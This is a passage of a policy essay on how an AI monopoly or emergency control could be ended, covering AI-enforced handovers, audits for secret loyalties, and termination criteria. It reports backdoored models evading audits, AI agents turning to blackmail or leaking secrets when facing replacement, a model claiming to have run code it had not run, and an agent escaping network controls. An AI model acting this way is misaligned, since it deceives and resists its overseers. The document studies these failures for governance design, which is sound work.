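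The saved AI would then interpret the goal in new situations. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American Constitution. The institution would start a fresh copy for each hard case, so nothing the AI had learned since its creation could influence the ruling. Whoever briefed the copy could still slant the facts, so Finnveden and his colleagues suggest briefing several copies differently and comparing their answers.

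AI systems that act in the world have to keep learning, and what they learn might gradually change their goals. To prevent this drift, the institution could reset its systems often, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and test them all in simulated crises. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep them away from it, in the extreme case by halting progress in philosophy.

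The institution would also have to survive attacks. It could keep worldwide backups of everything it needed, and if it already had military and economic dominance, it could afford to watch anyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour.

They think the arguments about storage and defense are solid, but are less sure that people can give AI the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. Lock-in makes that problem easier than usual, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive safety methods by banning faster competitors.

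### The same tools for a dictator and a handover

Dictators have lost power through foreign invasion, their own deaths, or revolts by their own soldiers. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that abolishing aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. That suggests AI will entrench dictators mainly by replacing their supporters.

But the goal could equally be to hold an election in 2032 and obey the winner. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make an institution resistant to every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes. They also suggest that rival groups could jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise between them and give it the military power to do so. In theory, this would solve the commitment problem.

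Enforcing a handover is easier than enforcing permanent rule in one respect, because the enforcer has to last only a few years. However, a dictator would repair, power and protect an AI that kept him in charge, whereas the temporary holder of power may be trying to disable the AI that enforces the handover. The argument for lock-in assumes an institution that is already dominant and wants to preserve itself. It therefore supports fears of AI-enabled dictatorship much more than hopes for an AI-enforced handover.

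### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A more modest proposal, which O'Keefe and colleagues call law-following AI, would leave the holder's AI systems doing their ordinary jobs but train them to refuse illegal orders. The systems would reject illegal actions even when those actions served the people they worked for (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). This would replace a check that Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* predicts governments will lose as AI takes over their officials' jobs.

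Law-following AI agents would work well with an expiry date on the holder's authority. Once that authority lapsed, the holder's orders would be unlawful, so its whole AI workforce should stop obeying that day. This protection fails if the holder can change the law, so the agents would have to follow a charter that the holder could not amend alone.

O'Keefe also pointed out that lawless AI agents undermine agreements made before AGI exists. Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to share the profits from AGI so that neither has to rush. The winner's AI might later send the money to the winner's shareholders through channels the loser can't trace, or corrupt the courts that hear the loser's complaint. A company that foresees this won't sign, even if its rival now intends to pay.

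*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the idea to governments. A state's AI agents would obey its orders unless they breached a designated treaty. The paper calls loyal but lawless agents "henchmen" and explains that they would harm even an honest government, because they might break a treaty without orders and other countries would assume they were violating it. They would also be less likely than human staff to leak evidence of a violation, and would not fear prosecution. The paper cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

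Before acting, a treaty-following agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach and consider what they could mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if that chance was higher than the treaty allowed.

AI systems may soon know enough law to enforce the promise. In a leading international moot court competition in 2025, anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, though judges found their substantive analysis weak. An AI's stated reasons also may not be its real ones. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis questioned AI models about customary international law, the models described the correct method but had not used it. Partner governments would want to read an AI enforcer's reasoning but couldn't fully trust it.

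Refusal also isn't enough on its own, because a holder can keep power by failing to hand over the keys. The enforcer therefore needs some duties to act. Leskelä reviews several other ways for AI systems to make commitments to one another, and most could be adapted to a promise made to people.

| Device | Possible use in a handover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Other governments inspect how the enforcer makes decisions | Current AI is hard to interpret |
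| Central arbitrator | A more capable AI, built jointly, checks the enforcer's intentions | It would be costly, and its builders would have to trust it |
| Network of trust | A government that both sides trust vouches for the enforcer | There may be no such government |
| Automatic mechanism | Access to computers ends on a fixed date | It can't adapt to surprises |
| Delegation | An agent with different goals from the holder's runs the handover | Others must still verify those goals |
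| Reputation and punishment | The holder keeps smaller promises first | It may still break the last and largest one |

### Writing the terms and training the enforcer

Suppose a project has sole control of the most advanced AI until March 1, 2031, when it must hand its computers to several licensed developers. A group of AI systems controls access to those computers and enforces the handover. On that date, the AI systems must cancel the project's passwords and keys and issue new ones to the developers.

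The project's founders and the future recipients should write the terms together before the project starts. They can't simply copy laws made for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI, and that actions that are harmless when a person takes them can be harmful at an AI's speed or scale. A rule against "intentionally delaying" the handover would lead to disputes. A list of the keys to cancel at noon on March 1 would be clearer.

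The holder shouldn't train the enforcer alone, although it will probably employ most of the experts. The recipients could instead have a joint team adapt an older model that outsiders have studied for years. Controlling access doesn't require the most capable AI, though an older model might be easier for the holder's newer ones to deceive.

The team would then have to check whether the enforcer follows its specification, the document that describes how it should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested developers' models against their own published specifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64, with each company's own model as the judge. Current models may do better than these, which date from early to mid 2025, but greater capability has not solved the problem, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

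Several copies could vote on each decision. If each copy followed the specification 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would do so about 95% of the time. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the holder would look for a trick that fooled all of them. Using models from different developers should help, unless the developers trained them on the same flawed data.

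### Checking for hidden loyalties

An enforcer might fail by accident or because someone gave it a secret loyalty to the holder. A secretly loyal enforcer could pass every rehearsal and still find a reason to extend the holder's term.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models that favored one politician in particular circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. They then tested whether an auditor could expose the loyalty by questioning the models. None of their standard questioning methods found it when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what circumstances triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, those methods succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on the main models.

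In a handover, the auditors would at least have a short list of suspects, starting with the holder and its senior staff. They could also ask the same questions thousands of times, so even a low success rate would be useful. But when Lamerton and Roger trained models on planted material mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data, at most about 3% of attempts exposed those models.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of these diluted models' training data. In the least diluted mixture, five of the seven samples it rated most worrying were planted. In the most diluted mixture, only one of the top three was planted, though even one could prompt an investigation. The recipients should therefore insist on seeing the enforcer's training data. However, some newer techniques hide a trait in data that looks innocent, so a search that finds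 nothing would not rule out a hidden trait.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test on 56 models with planted behaviors, some of them secret loyalties to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. The tool worked far better on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions than on models that had learned it from examples. When models trained on examples also had stronger training in concealment, the tool gave little advantage. A determined saboteur would presumably choose the training method that is harder to detect. However, the investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might find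 more.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Its method is to retrain a small part of a model on obvious examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form usually picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. For example, an earlier search had shown that one model sometimes claimed to have run code when it hadn't. Retraining 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out this behavior about 64% as strongly as retraining all of them. Two behaviors that the search had not found did not appear at all.

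The auditor has to guess the behavior but not its trigger. This suits a handover quite well, since everyone already knows that the behavior to fear is helping the holder stay after the deadline. But Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and their largest model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Auditors also need their own tools, because someone who controls the enforcer's training might also sabotage the AI that monitors it. For this reason, *a research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate, and that developers restrict even their executives' access to training. In the example, the future recipients should choose the auditors, and the project's head should not be able to single-handedly change the training data or code.

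### Whether someone could undo the training

If the auditors find a secret loyalty, they may be unable to remove it. Earlier research that Lamerton and Roger review found that hidden behaviors can survive safety training, and that training against them can conceal them instead. Nobody has established whether a secret loyalty can be removed without knowing what triggers it. The auditors would do better to discard the model and start again from one they trusted. That takes time, so the audit should finish well before the project gets its full powers.

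A holder that wanted to remove an honest enforcer's loyalty to the charter would probably have less trouble. When Kane and colleagues retrained all of a model's adjustable parameters, it learned even behaviors it had shown no sign of having. Their results suggest that anyone who has the weights can teach a model to behave differently, though they were not trying to defeat an enforcer. The holder would also know exactly what it wanted to change and could keep testing until it succeeded.

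The enforcer's good character is therefore little protection if the holder can alter or replace its weights. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same problem of how governments could prove that the agents they deploy are, and remain, the ones they agreed on. The recipients could keep the enforcer's weights on their own territory and have the project's computers accept instructions only from that copy. They would still have to guard against someone rewiring the computers.

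### Refusals, amendments and mistakes

The enforcer should refuse to give access to anyone who isn't on the agreed list, accept new instructions from the holder alone, or postpone the deadline at the holder's request. The project's other AI systems need similar rules. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI systems that do research refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security. A holder that wanted to retrain the enforcer would then need human engineers, who might tell others.

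An AI system used to enforce the promise should not refuse orders merely because it considers them unwise. Every extra reason for refusal gives the AI more power over how the project is governed, and gives whoever controls the project another argument for replacing the AI.

The founders and recipients should be able to amend the terms together, perhaps with split keys. The enforcer must accept any valid amendment, including one that replaces the enforcer. *Treaty-Following AI* describes tests in which leading AI agents facing replacement or a change in their goals turned to blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to. The founders should therefore rehearse replacing the enforcer before the project begins and every few months afterward.

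The terms may also turn out to be wrong. Suppose that in February 2031 criminals take over one of the licensed developers. A simple timer would still give them the computers. Leskelä cites nuclear warning systems that nearly caused launches because their designers had not foreseen unusual weather. An enforcer with wide discretion could refuse to hand the computers over, but the holder might use its own, more capable AI to persuade the enforcer that every recipient was dangerous.

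The enforcer could instead be allowed to pause the handover once, for 30 days. Nobody could train new models during the pause, so the holder would gain little by inventing an emergency. The parties that can amend the terms would decide what to do about the disputed developer. If they failed to decide, the handover would go ahead without that developer. This follows a suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution facing a question it can't safely resolve should choose an imperfect option that is certainly not catastrophic.

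### Installing the enforcer in time

The strongest objection to this plan is that AI may not become reliable enough to enforce the promise until the holder is already dominant. The founders have to install the enforcer while the holder still needs their consent, because a dominant holder can switch it off. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI cannot yet do the job reliably.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI with the right stabilizing features might take extra time to develop after AGI arrives. Forethought puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. In such an explosion, the holder might go from needing its partners to ignoring them in a few months, and the founders could easily take that long to agree on who should audit the enforcer.

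The founders could begin with much simpler duties. An ordinary program can cancel a password on a fixed date, and today's AI can already watch for attempts to change that program. The founders could add more demanding duties as the evidence improved. The holder's AI workforce could follow the charter from the first day, so the holder would never have a fully obedient workforce to use against the enforcer.

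The enforcer also doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier payoff example, if people had a 10% chance of removing the holder, an enforcer with an independent 15% chance would be enough to make leaving the better choice. However, the holder must still believe in that 15% chance on the last day, after it has had years to look for weaknesses. If the holder can experiment on a copy of the enforcer in private, its estimate may fall close to zero.

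An AI enforcer can't stop a holder from cutting its cables, but it can make a takeover slower and more visible. If it sends partner governments a signed message every hour, a missing message will alert them within an hour that something is wrong. They still need some way to respond, such as cutting off the data centers' electricity. An AI enforcer is therefore a poor substitute for outside leverage, and the founders should be wary of anyone who cites it as a reason to give up that leverage.

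### Binding everyone to a mistake

A second objection is that an enforcer strong enough to restrain the holder might also restrain everyone else. By 2031, it might be obvious that sharing the strongest models among several developers would let terrorists build weapons. If nobody could stop the handover, the promise would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* also warns that lock-in can happen gradually. A government might make its arrangements stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, without ever deciding to make them permanent.

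Narrow terms limit the damage an enforcer can do. An enforcer that controls only access to certain computers can make a serious mistake, but it can't govern a country or arrest its critics. However, narrow terms also leave the holder free to look for power elsewhere, for example by building a second data center that the terms don't cover. The founders could reduce this risk by covering all computers above a certain size and letting inspectors report new ones.

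The enforcer's authority should also expire. If it ended before March 1, 2031, the holder could wait for it to lapse. If it ended only after a successful handover, a faulty term could keep the enforcer running forever. A reasonable compromise would be to end it 90 days after the handover or two years after the original deadline, whichever came first. A holder that could resist for two years would still win, but by then the enforcer would probably have failed. Legislatures have often renewed other temporary powers, so an ordinary vote should not be enough to renew this one.

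Allowing many parties to amend the terms protects against unforeseen errors, but it also gives the holder people to bribe or frighten. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of seven parties has a 90% chance of approving a needed correction and a 30% chance of giving in to the holder. If they act independently and five must agree, a needed correction passes about 97% of the time and a corrupt amendment about 3%. Requiring all seven would stop almost every corrupt amendment but block more than half of the needed corrections. As with the shared kill switches, however, frightened governments would not decide independently, so at least some of the seven should be parties that don't depend on the holder for money or protection.

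The recipients may want to keep the enforcer after the handover, because they could use it to cut off a rival's computers. Parties that receive nothing in the handover should therefore hold the power to shut it down, and they should be able to do so without the recipients' consent once the new keys work.

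## Deciding that the emergency is over

A fixed end date leaves little room for dispute, but one that legislators choose in 2027 could fall in the most dangerous month of the acute risk period. Many AI plans would therefore keep control in place until the danger has passed. Such a plan needs a *termination criterion*, the condition for declaring the emergency over, and an *adjudicator*, the body that decides whether that condition has been met.

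### Five kinds of criterion and how to cheat on them

A holder who likes being in charge will want the emergency to continue, while a company that wants to race again will want someone to declare it over. Either can manipulate any of the usual criteria for ending it.

| Criterion | Example | How a holder can stay too long | How others can end control too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 1, 2031 | Win a renewal | Prepare in secret and wait |
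| Event | A licensing system starts work | Delay the event | Pass a licensing law but hire no inspectors |
| Measured threshold | Models pass a set of safety tests | Keep making the tests harder | Train models to pass the tests |
| Expert finding | A panel certifies that development is safe | Appoint pessimists and withhold reassuring evidence | Appoint optimists |
| Political vote | Legislators vote to end control | Frighten them with secret briefings | Promise them jobs and tax revenue |

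Combining two criteria protects against only one kind of cheating. If control ends as soon as either a panel certifies safety or ten years pass, a holder who captures the panel can stay only until the tenth year. If control ends only when both have happened, racing companies can't capture the panel to end control early, but a holder who captures it can stay forever. The founders have to decide whether they fear the companies or the holder more, and for a monopoly on superintelligence, I would fear the holder more.

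### Why even an honest holder waits too long

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and each further year of control does society 50 units of harm through lost freedom, competition and useful technology. Society should end control once another year would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points. A holder who would suffer all the harm of a catastrophe but only 5 units of the yearly harm from control will wait until another year would lower the chance by less than 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

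That difference can prolong control by many years. If the danger starts at 20% and halves every year, society would end control after two years and the holder after a little more than five. If the danger falls by only a tenth each year, society would end control after about 13 years and the holder after about 35. The holder can overstay like this without lying or exaggerating. If it gains more than 5 a year from its position, it will never want to leave, however safe the world becomes.

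The estimated loss of 50 from each year of control may also be too low. If the holder has a 2% chance each year of making its control permanent, and founders consider that as bad as the catastrophe, the yearly loss rises to 70 and control should end at 7%.

Nobody can measure these chances to within a few percentage points. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the gap between 0.5% and 5%, so a holder can nearly always find a respected expert who thinks it should keep control. The threshold is therefore more useful for choosing adjudicators than for deciding whether the emergency is over. The adjudicators should be people who bear the burdens of control as well as the risk of ending it.

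### Courts that had to say whether a war was over

American judges have mostly let politicians decide when an emergency is over. An exception is *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), which concerned rent controls in the District of Columbia. Congress had imposed them in 1919, when the First World War had left Washington short of housing, and had later extended them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, whatever the legislature has declared. He thought common knowledge was enough to show that the emergency was over by 1924. But the disputed rents dated from 1922, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to find out what conditions had been like then.

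In 1948 the Court twice let wartime powers continue. *Woods v. Miller* again concerned rent control, more than a year after President Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities in the Second World War. The justices unanimously upheld the controls because the war had caused the housing shortage. Justice Robert Jackson agreed reluctantly, warning that war powers would be "as permanent as the war debts" if they lasted as long as the effects of war.

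Four months later, the Court decided *Ludecke v. Watkins*. The government wanted to deport Kurt Ludecke, a German and former Nazi, under a 1798 law on enemy aliens, although Germany had surrendered three years earlier. Five of the nine justices ruled that the president and Congress decide when a war ends, and that judges should not second-guess them. The formal state of war with Germany continued until October 1951. The government could therefore keep its power to deport enemy aliens for longer by delaying the formal end of the war.

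Judges could see whether Washington had enough apartments, but they had no good way to assess how much harm a former Nazi might do in 1948. The danger from AI will probably be hard for them to assess, as it was in Ludecke's case, because the holder will have the strongest models and most of the test results. A founding statute that relies on courts should give them their own technical experts and direct access to the models.

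### Asking whether the power is still needed

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Britain used this exception after the September 11 attacks to hold foreign terrorism suspects without trial, many of them in Belmarsh prison in London. In December 2004, eight of the nine law lords who heard the detainees' case accepted that there was an emergency, although the government had chosen not to ask them to read its secret evidence. But eight of the nine ruled against the detentions. Most of them thought the policy made no sense as a response to the danger, since it left British suspects free and allowed foreign ones to leave for any country that would take them.

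The ruling did not directly free anyone, but Parliament let the power lapse in March 2005 and replaced it with restrictions on suspects' movements. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the law lords that there had been an emergency and that the detentions were unlawful. It noted that its past decisions had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary.

European judges rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. When the European Commission of Human Rights rejected such a claim by Greece's military rulers in 1969, Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights. An adjudicator that cannot make a holder obey may lose its authority over that holder.

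The Belmarsh judges would not say that the emergency was over, but they ruled that the danger did not justify the power under challenge. An AI adjudicator could do the same, and might find it much easier to rule that a monopoly is no longer necessary than that superintelligence is no longer dangerous.

Israel has been in a state of emergency since May 1948, when its provisional legislature declared one days after independence. Since the 1990s the Knesset, its parliament, has had to vote at least once a year to extend the emergency, and it always has. Israel has faced real wars throughout, but legislators also have a legal reason to vote yes. Some statutes, including ones on detention without trial and the supply of goods, apply only while an emergency is in force, so ending it would leave gaps in ordinary law. A civil rights group asked the Supreme Court in 1999 to end the emergency. The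 court dismissed the case in 2012, partly because the government was slowly rewriting those statutes. If hospitals or banks came to rely on permits that were valid only during an AI emergency, ending it would be hard for the same reason.

The World Health Organization (WHO) handled the end of an emergency better. It declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020, and a committee of outside experts reviewed the declaration about every three months. In January 2023 the committee advised keeping the declaration in place. On May 4 it advised ending the emergency, citing falling deaths and hospital admissions and high levels of immunity. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed the next day, although he said COVID-19 had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week. He arranged for long-term advice to replace the emergency recommendations.

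WHO only had to claim that the disease no longer needed to be treated as an emergency, not that it was gone. The committee could also use figures from many governments, and WHO lost little by following the committee's advice, because the declaration had given WHO few powers. A panel reviewing an AI monopoly would have neither advantage unless the founders arranged for independent evidence and kept the panel's jobs and budget separate from the monopoly.

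### What the AI proposals say about ending

Plans to halt AI development often state in a single phrase when the halt would end. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a proposal to restrict "godlike" AI until experts and policymakers are confident that it is safe. Tens of thousands of people signed a better-known statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

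This wording makes both conditions necessary, but doesn't oblige anyone to lift the ban once both hold. It also doesn't specify who decides whether they hold, or what counts as "broad" or "strong". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If "broad consensus" meant that 90% of researchers put the chance below 10%, the share who don't would have to fall from 38% to 10%. But it could also fall that far because worried researchers had left the field.

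Public support is easier to measure. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 5% of people supported fast, unregulated development and 64% opposed building superhuman AI until it was proven safe. The 64% made their support depend on scientists' judgment, so the second condition, public support, may add little to the first.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a longer plan called *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, though the restrictions would not automatically expire at the end of that period. Later phases would create stable international institutions and then AI that people can control. In the magazine *Persuasion*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called for an international ban without naming any condition for ending it.

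The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is far more detailed. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, and authorities would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that if sanctions and other methods failed, states could use narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

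Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have succeeded at relevant problems for years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

Under the last condition, the halt would end by creating another centralized project, which would need its own criterion for ending. None of the four conditions appears in the treaty's articles on duration and amendment. The treaty would last indefinitely, and only a unanimous Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend it. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, which the council could ignore. A country that left would have to surrender or disable its large AI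 chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues want unanimity because it protects the restrictions from short-term pressure. But it also lets either superpower keep the restrictions in place forever. A government that had secretly found a way to cheat would have a strong reason to keep them, because they would still bind its rival.

The draft has better rules for ending an attack than for ending the treaty. An attacking state must publish the conditions under which it will stop. It must then stop as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, inspectors verify that the target has given up or destroyed its equipment, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The same approach could work for the whole treaty if, at the start, the council had to publish the conditions for ending it, and an independent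 body could later certify that they had been met.

The expert committee in Forethought's draft treaty would decide when AGI had arrived, not when the danger was over. AI would count as AGI only once it could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of skill. A project that wanted to put off the permanent settlement could leave its AI bad at a few jobs, or use accounting that made the AI look expensive. It couldn't delay beyond 2045, but it might have superintelligence in most fields before the five-year countdown began.

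Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* would let AI safety institutes decide when the risk has become unacceptable and a pause should begin. Most such institutes are government bodies that test AI models. They have relevant expertise but may find it hard to contradict the governments that fund them, which is a drawback if the same institutes also decide when the pause should end.

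### How the restrictions of 2026 ended

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Without such details, a company can hardly show that the danger has passed.

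Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

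On June 26 the government began easing the restrictions by letting a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter on June 30, 18 days after the order.

It isn't clear what persuaded him. Anthropic emphasizes the new filter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving the government earlier access to future models and significant computing power for its testing and research. If those commitments persuaded him, the department lifted the restriction as part of a bargain rather than because it found that the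 danger had passed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the same department that imposed and lifted the order, did the technical check. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear what danger ended on June 30. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the original problem. When the order arrived, Anthropic asked for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would have protected the public as well as the company, because outsiders could have checked whether the government lifted the order too soon.

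The restrictions may have applied to more than one company. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI said that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. It then announced a much broader pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The incident came only 23 days after the largest run was cleared to start, though that doesn't prove the August pause ended too early.

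Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its later promise to delay its next model by at least six weeks is easier to check, because anyone can count the weeks, but the length of the delay doesn't show whether the model has become safer.

In all these pauses, the company decided when to stop and when to resume, mostly on internal evidence. As far as the public knows, no outsider had to agree before training resumed. This may be acceptable for a voluntary pause, since a company that needed permission to resume might never pause. But it would be a poor model for a monopoly, because the holder would be judging whether to give up its own power.

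### If the danger never ends

All these criteria assume the danger will eventually pass. But people who learn how to build superintelligence won't forget, and building it will probably get cheaper. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would let anyone run up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would take about two years to complete the largest training run the draft allows. After four years of progress at the historical rate, it could match that result in about nine days.

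Miotti warns in Persuasion that superintelligence could become cheap enough within a few years to make monitoring impossible, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build it. Whoever held centralized control could therefore argue every year that the danger had grown and that they needed more power, and could eventually extend their inspections to home computers.

Scher and colleagues would slow this progress by restricting research, and use the time to make superintelligence safe. If that worked, people could eventually build it without losing control of it. Somebody could still build an unsafe version or misuse a safe one, so Scher and colleagues would keep strong controls. They also admit that the treaty might fail, and that leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

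Better defenses might make another dangerous AI system survivable, just as vaccines made COVID-19 less deadly. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, and even good defenses might arrive after the first attacks.

Anyone writing exact tests for safety today would probably be guessing, as some defenders of the draft argue. They say its governing body could judge the evidence when it exists. But the founders don't need to predict the future of alignment research to name the judges, give them access to the evidence and choose a default outcome if the judges cannot agree.

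A more convincing reply is that a permanent danger doesn't require a permanent holder. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, because people will always know how to make nerve gas, but it doesn't put one government in charge of the world's chemical industry. Suppose that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would be 8% without controls, 3% under a licensing system with inspections and 1% under a monopoly, and that none of these figures ever improves. With the earlier cost of 1,000 for a catastrophe, the yearly totals are:

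| Arrangement | Expected cost of catastrophe | Cost of the controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Monopoly | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Licensing | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The monopoly is better than nothing, so founders could reasonably begin with it. They should end it as soon as the licensing system works, even though the danger has not fallen and licensing is less safe. A holder who bears only a tenth of the cost of either set of controls would prefer to keep the monopoly, because its total would be 15 under the monopoly and 31 under licensing. Someone other than the holder should therefore build the licensing system and decide when it is ready.

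That body could include governments and companies that would regain some control, along with members who would gain nothing either way. It should be able to test the holder's models directly and publish what it finds. If it reached no decision by a fixed date, the licensing system could take over automatically.

This reply fails if licensing is much weaker than the founders hope. If licensing left a 6% chance of catastrophe, its total cost would be 70, and the monopoly would be the better choice every year. Founders who expect that should admit that they are proposing permanent rule and let people decide whether to accept it.

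## Dismantling wartime economic controls

During the two world wars, governments took control of large parts of their economies and promised to give it up afterwards. They mostly kept the promise, but at very different speeds. The American board that directed war production closed within two months of the armistice in 1918, while Britain was still rationing meat nine years after Germany surrendered. Like these wartime governments, a government ending an AI monopoly would have to return working businesses, equipment and staff as well as legal powers.

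### American industry after the First World War

The War Industries Board, created in July 1917, decided which factories got scarce materials and negotiated prices with their owners. Bernard Baruch, a Wall Street speculator, ran it from March 1918. Many of his officials were businessmen who worked for a dollar a year and expected to return to their companies. The board had no statute of its own. President Wilson relied mainly on the Overman Act of May 1918, which let him reorganize federal agencies until six months after the war.

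Baruch began lifting his orders within days of the armistice on November 11, 1918, and the board closed at the end of the year. Some manufacturers had asked him to stay and keep prices from falling, but he doubted he had the legal power to do so in peacetime. In February 1919 George Peek, one of his former officials, tried to manage prices through a new board in the Commerce Department. It collapsed that spring after the federal railway administration refused to pay the price Peek's board had agreed with steelmakers.

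The railway takeover was much bigger, covering most of the country's track and well over 1.5 million workers. Wilson seized the lines on December 28, 1917, under a 1916 army appropriations act that let him take over transport in wartime. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 guaranteed each company its average operating income from the three years to June 1917, roughly $900 million a year for the whole industry. The government also agreed to return the lines in about the same state of repair. The owners kept their shares, their boards and the right to claim damages.

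William McAdoo, who ran the railways for Wilson, asked Congress in December 1918 to extend federal control for five years. The railway unions wanted to go further, and their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the lines and have them run by a board with a third of the seats each for the public, the managers and the workers. Congress adopted neither plan. Shippers had seen freight rates rise by about a quarter in 1918, and the Treasury was covering losses that eventually exceeded $1 billion.

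Wilson announced in May 1919 that he would return the railways at the end of the year, and later moved the date to March 1, 1920. This forced Congress to settle the terms, which it did in an act that Wilson signed two days before the deadline. The 1918 act had set a much weaker deadline, letting the government keep the railways for 21 months after the proclamation of a peace treaty. Because the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, the United States did not proclaim peace with Germany until November 1921, so a president could have kept the railways until August 1923.

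The owners also got six more months of guaranteed income. But new rules let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, set minimum rates as well as maximum ones and take half of any profits above 6%.

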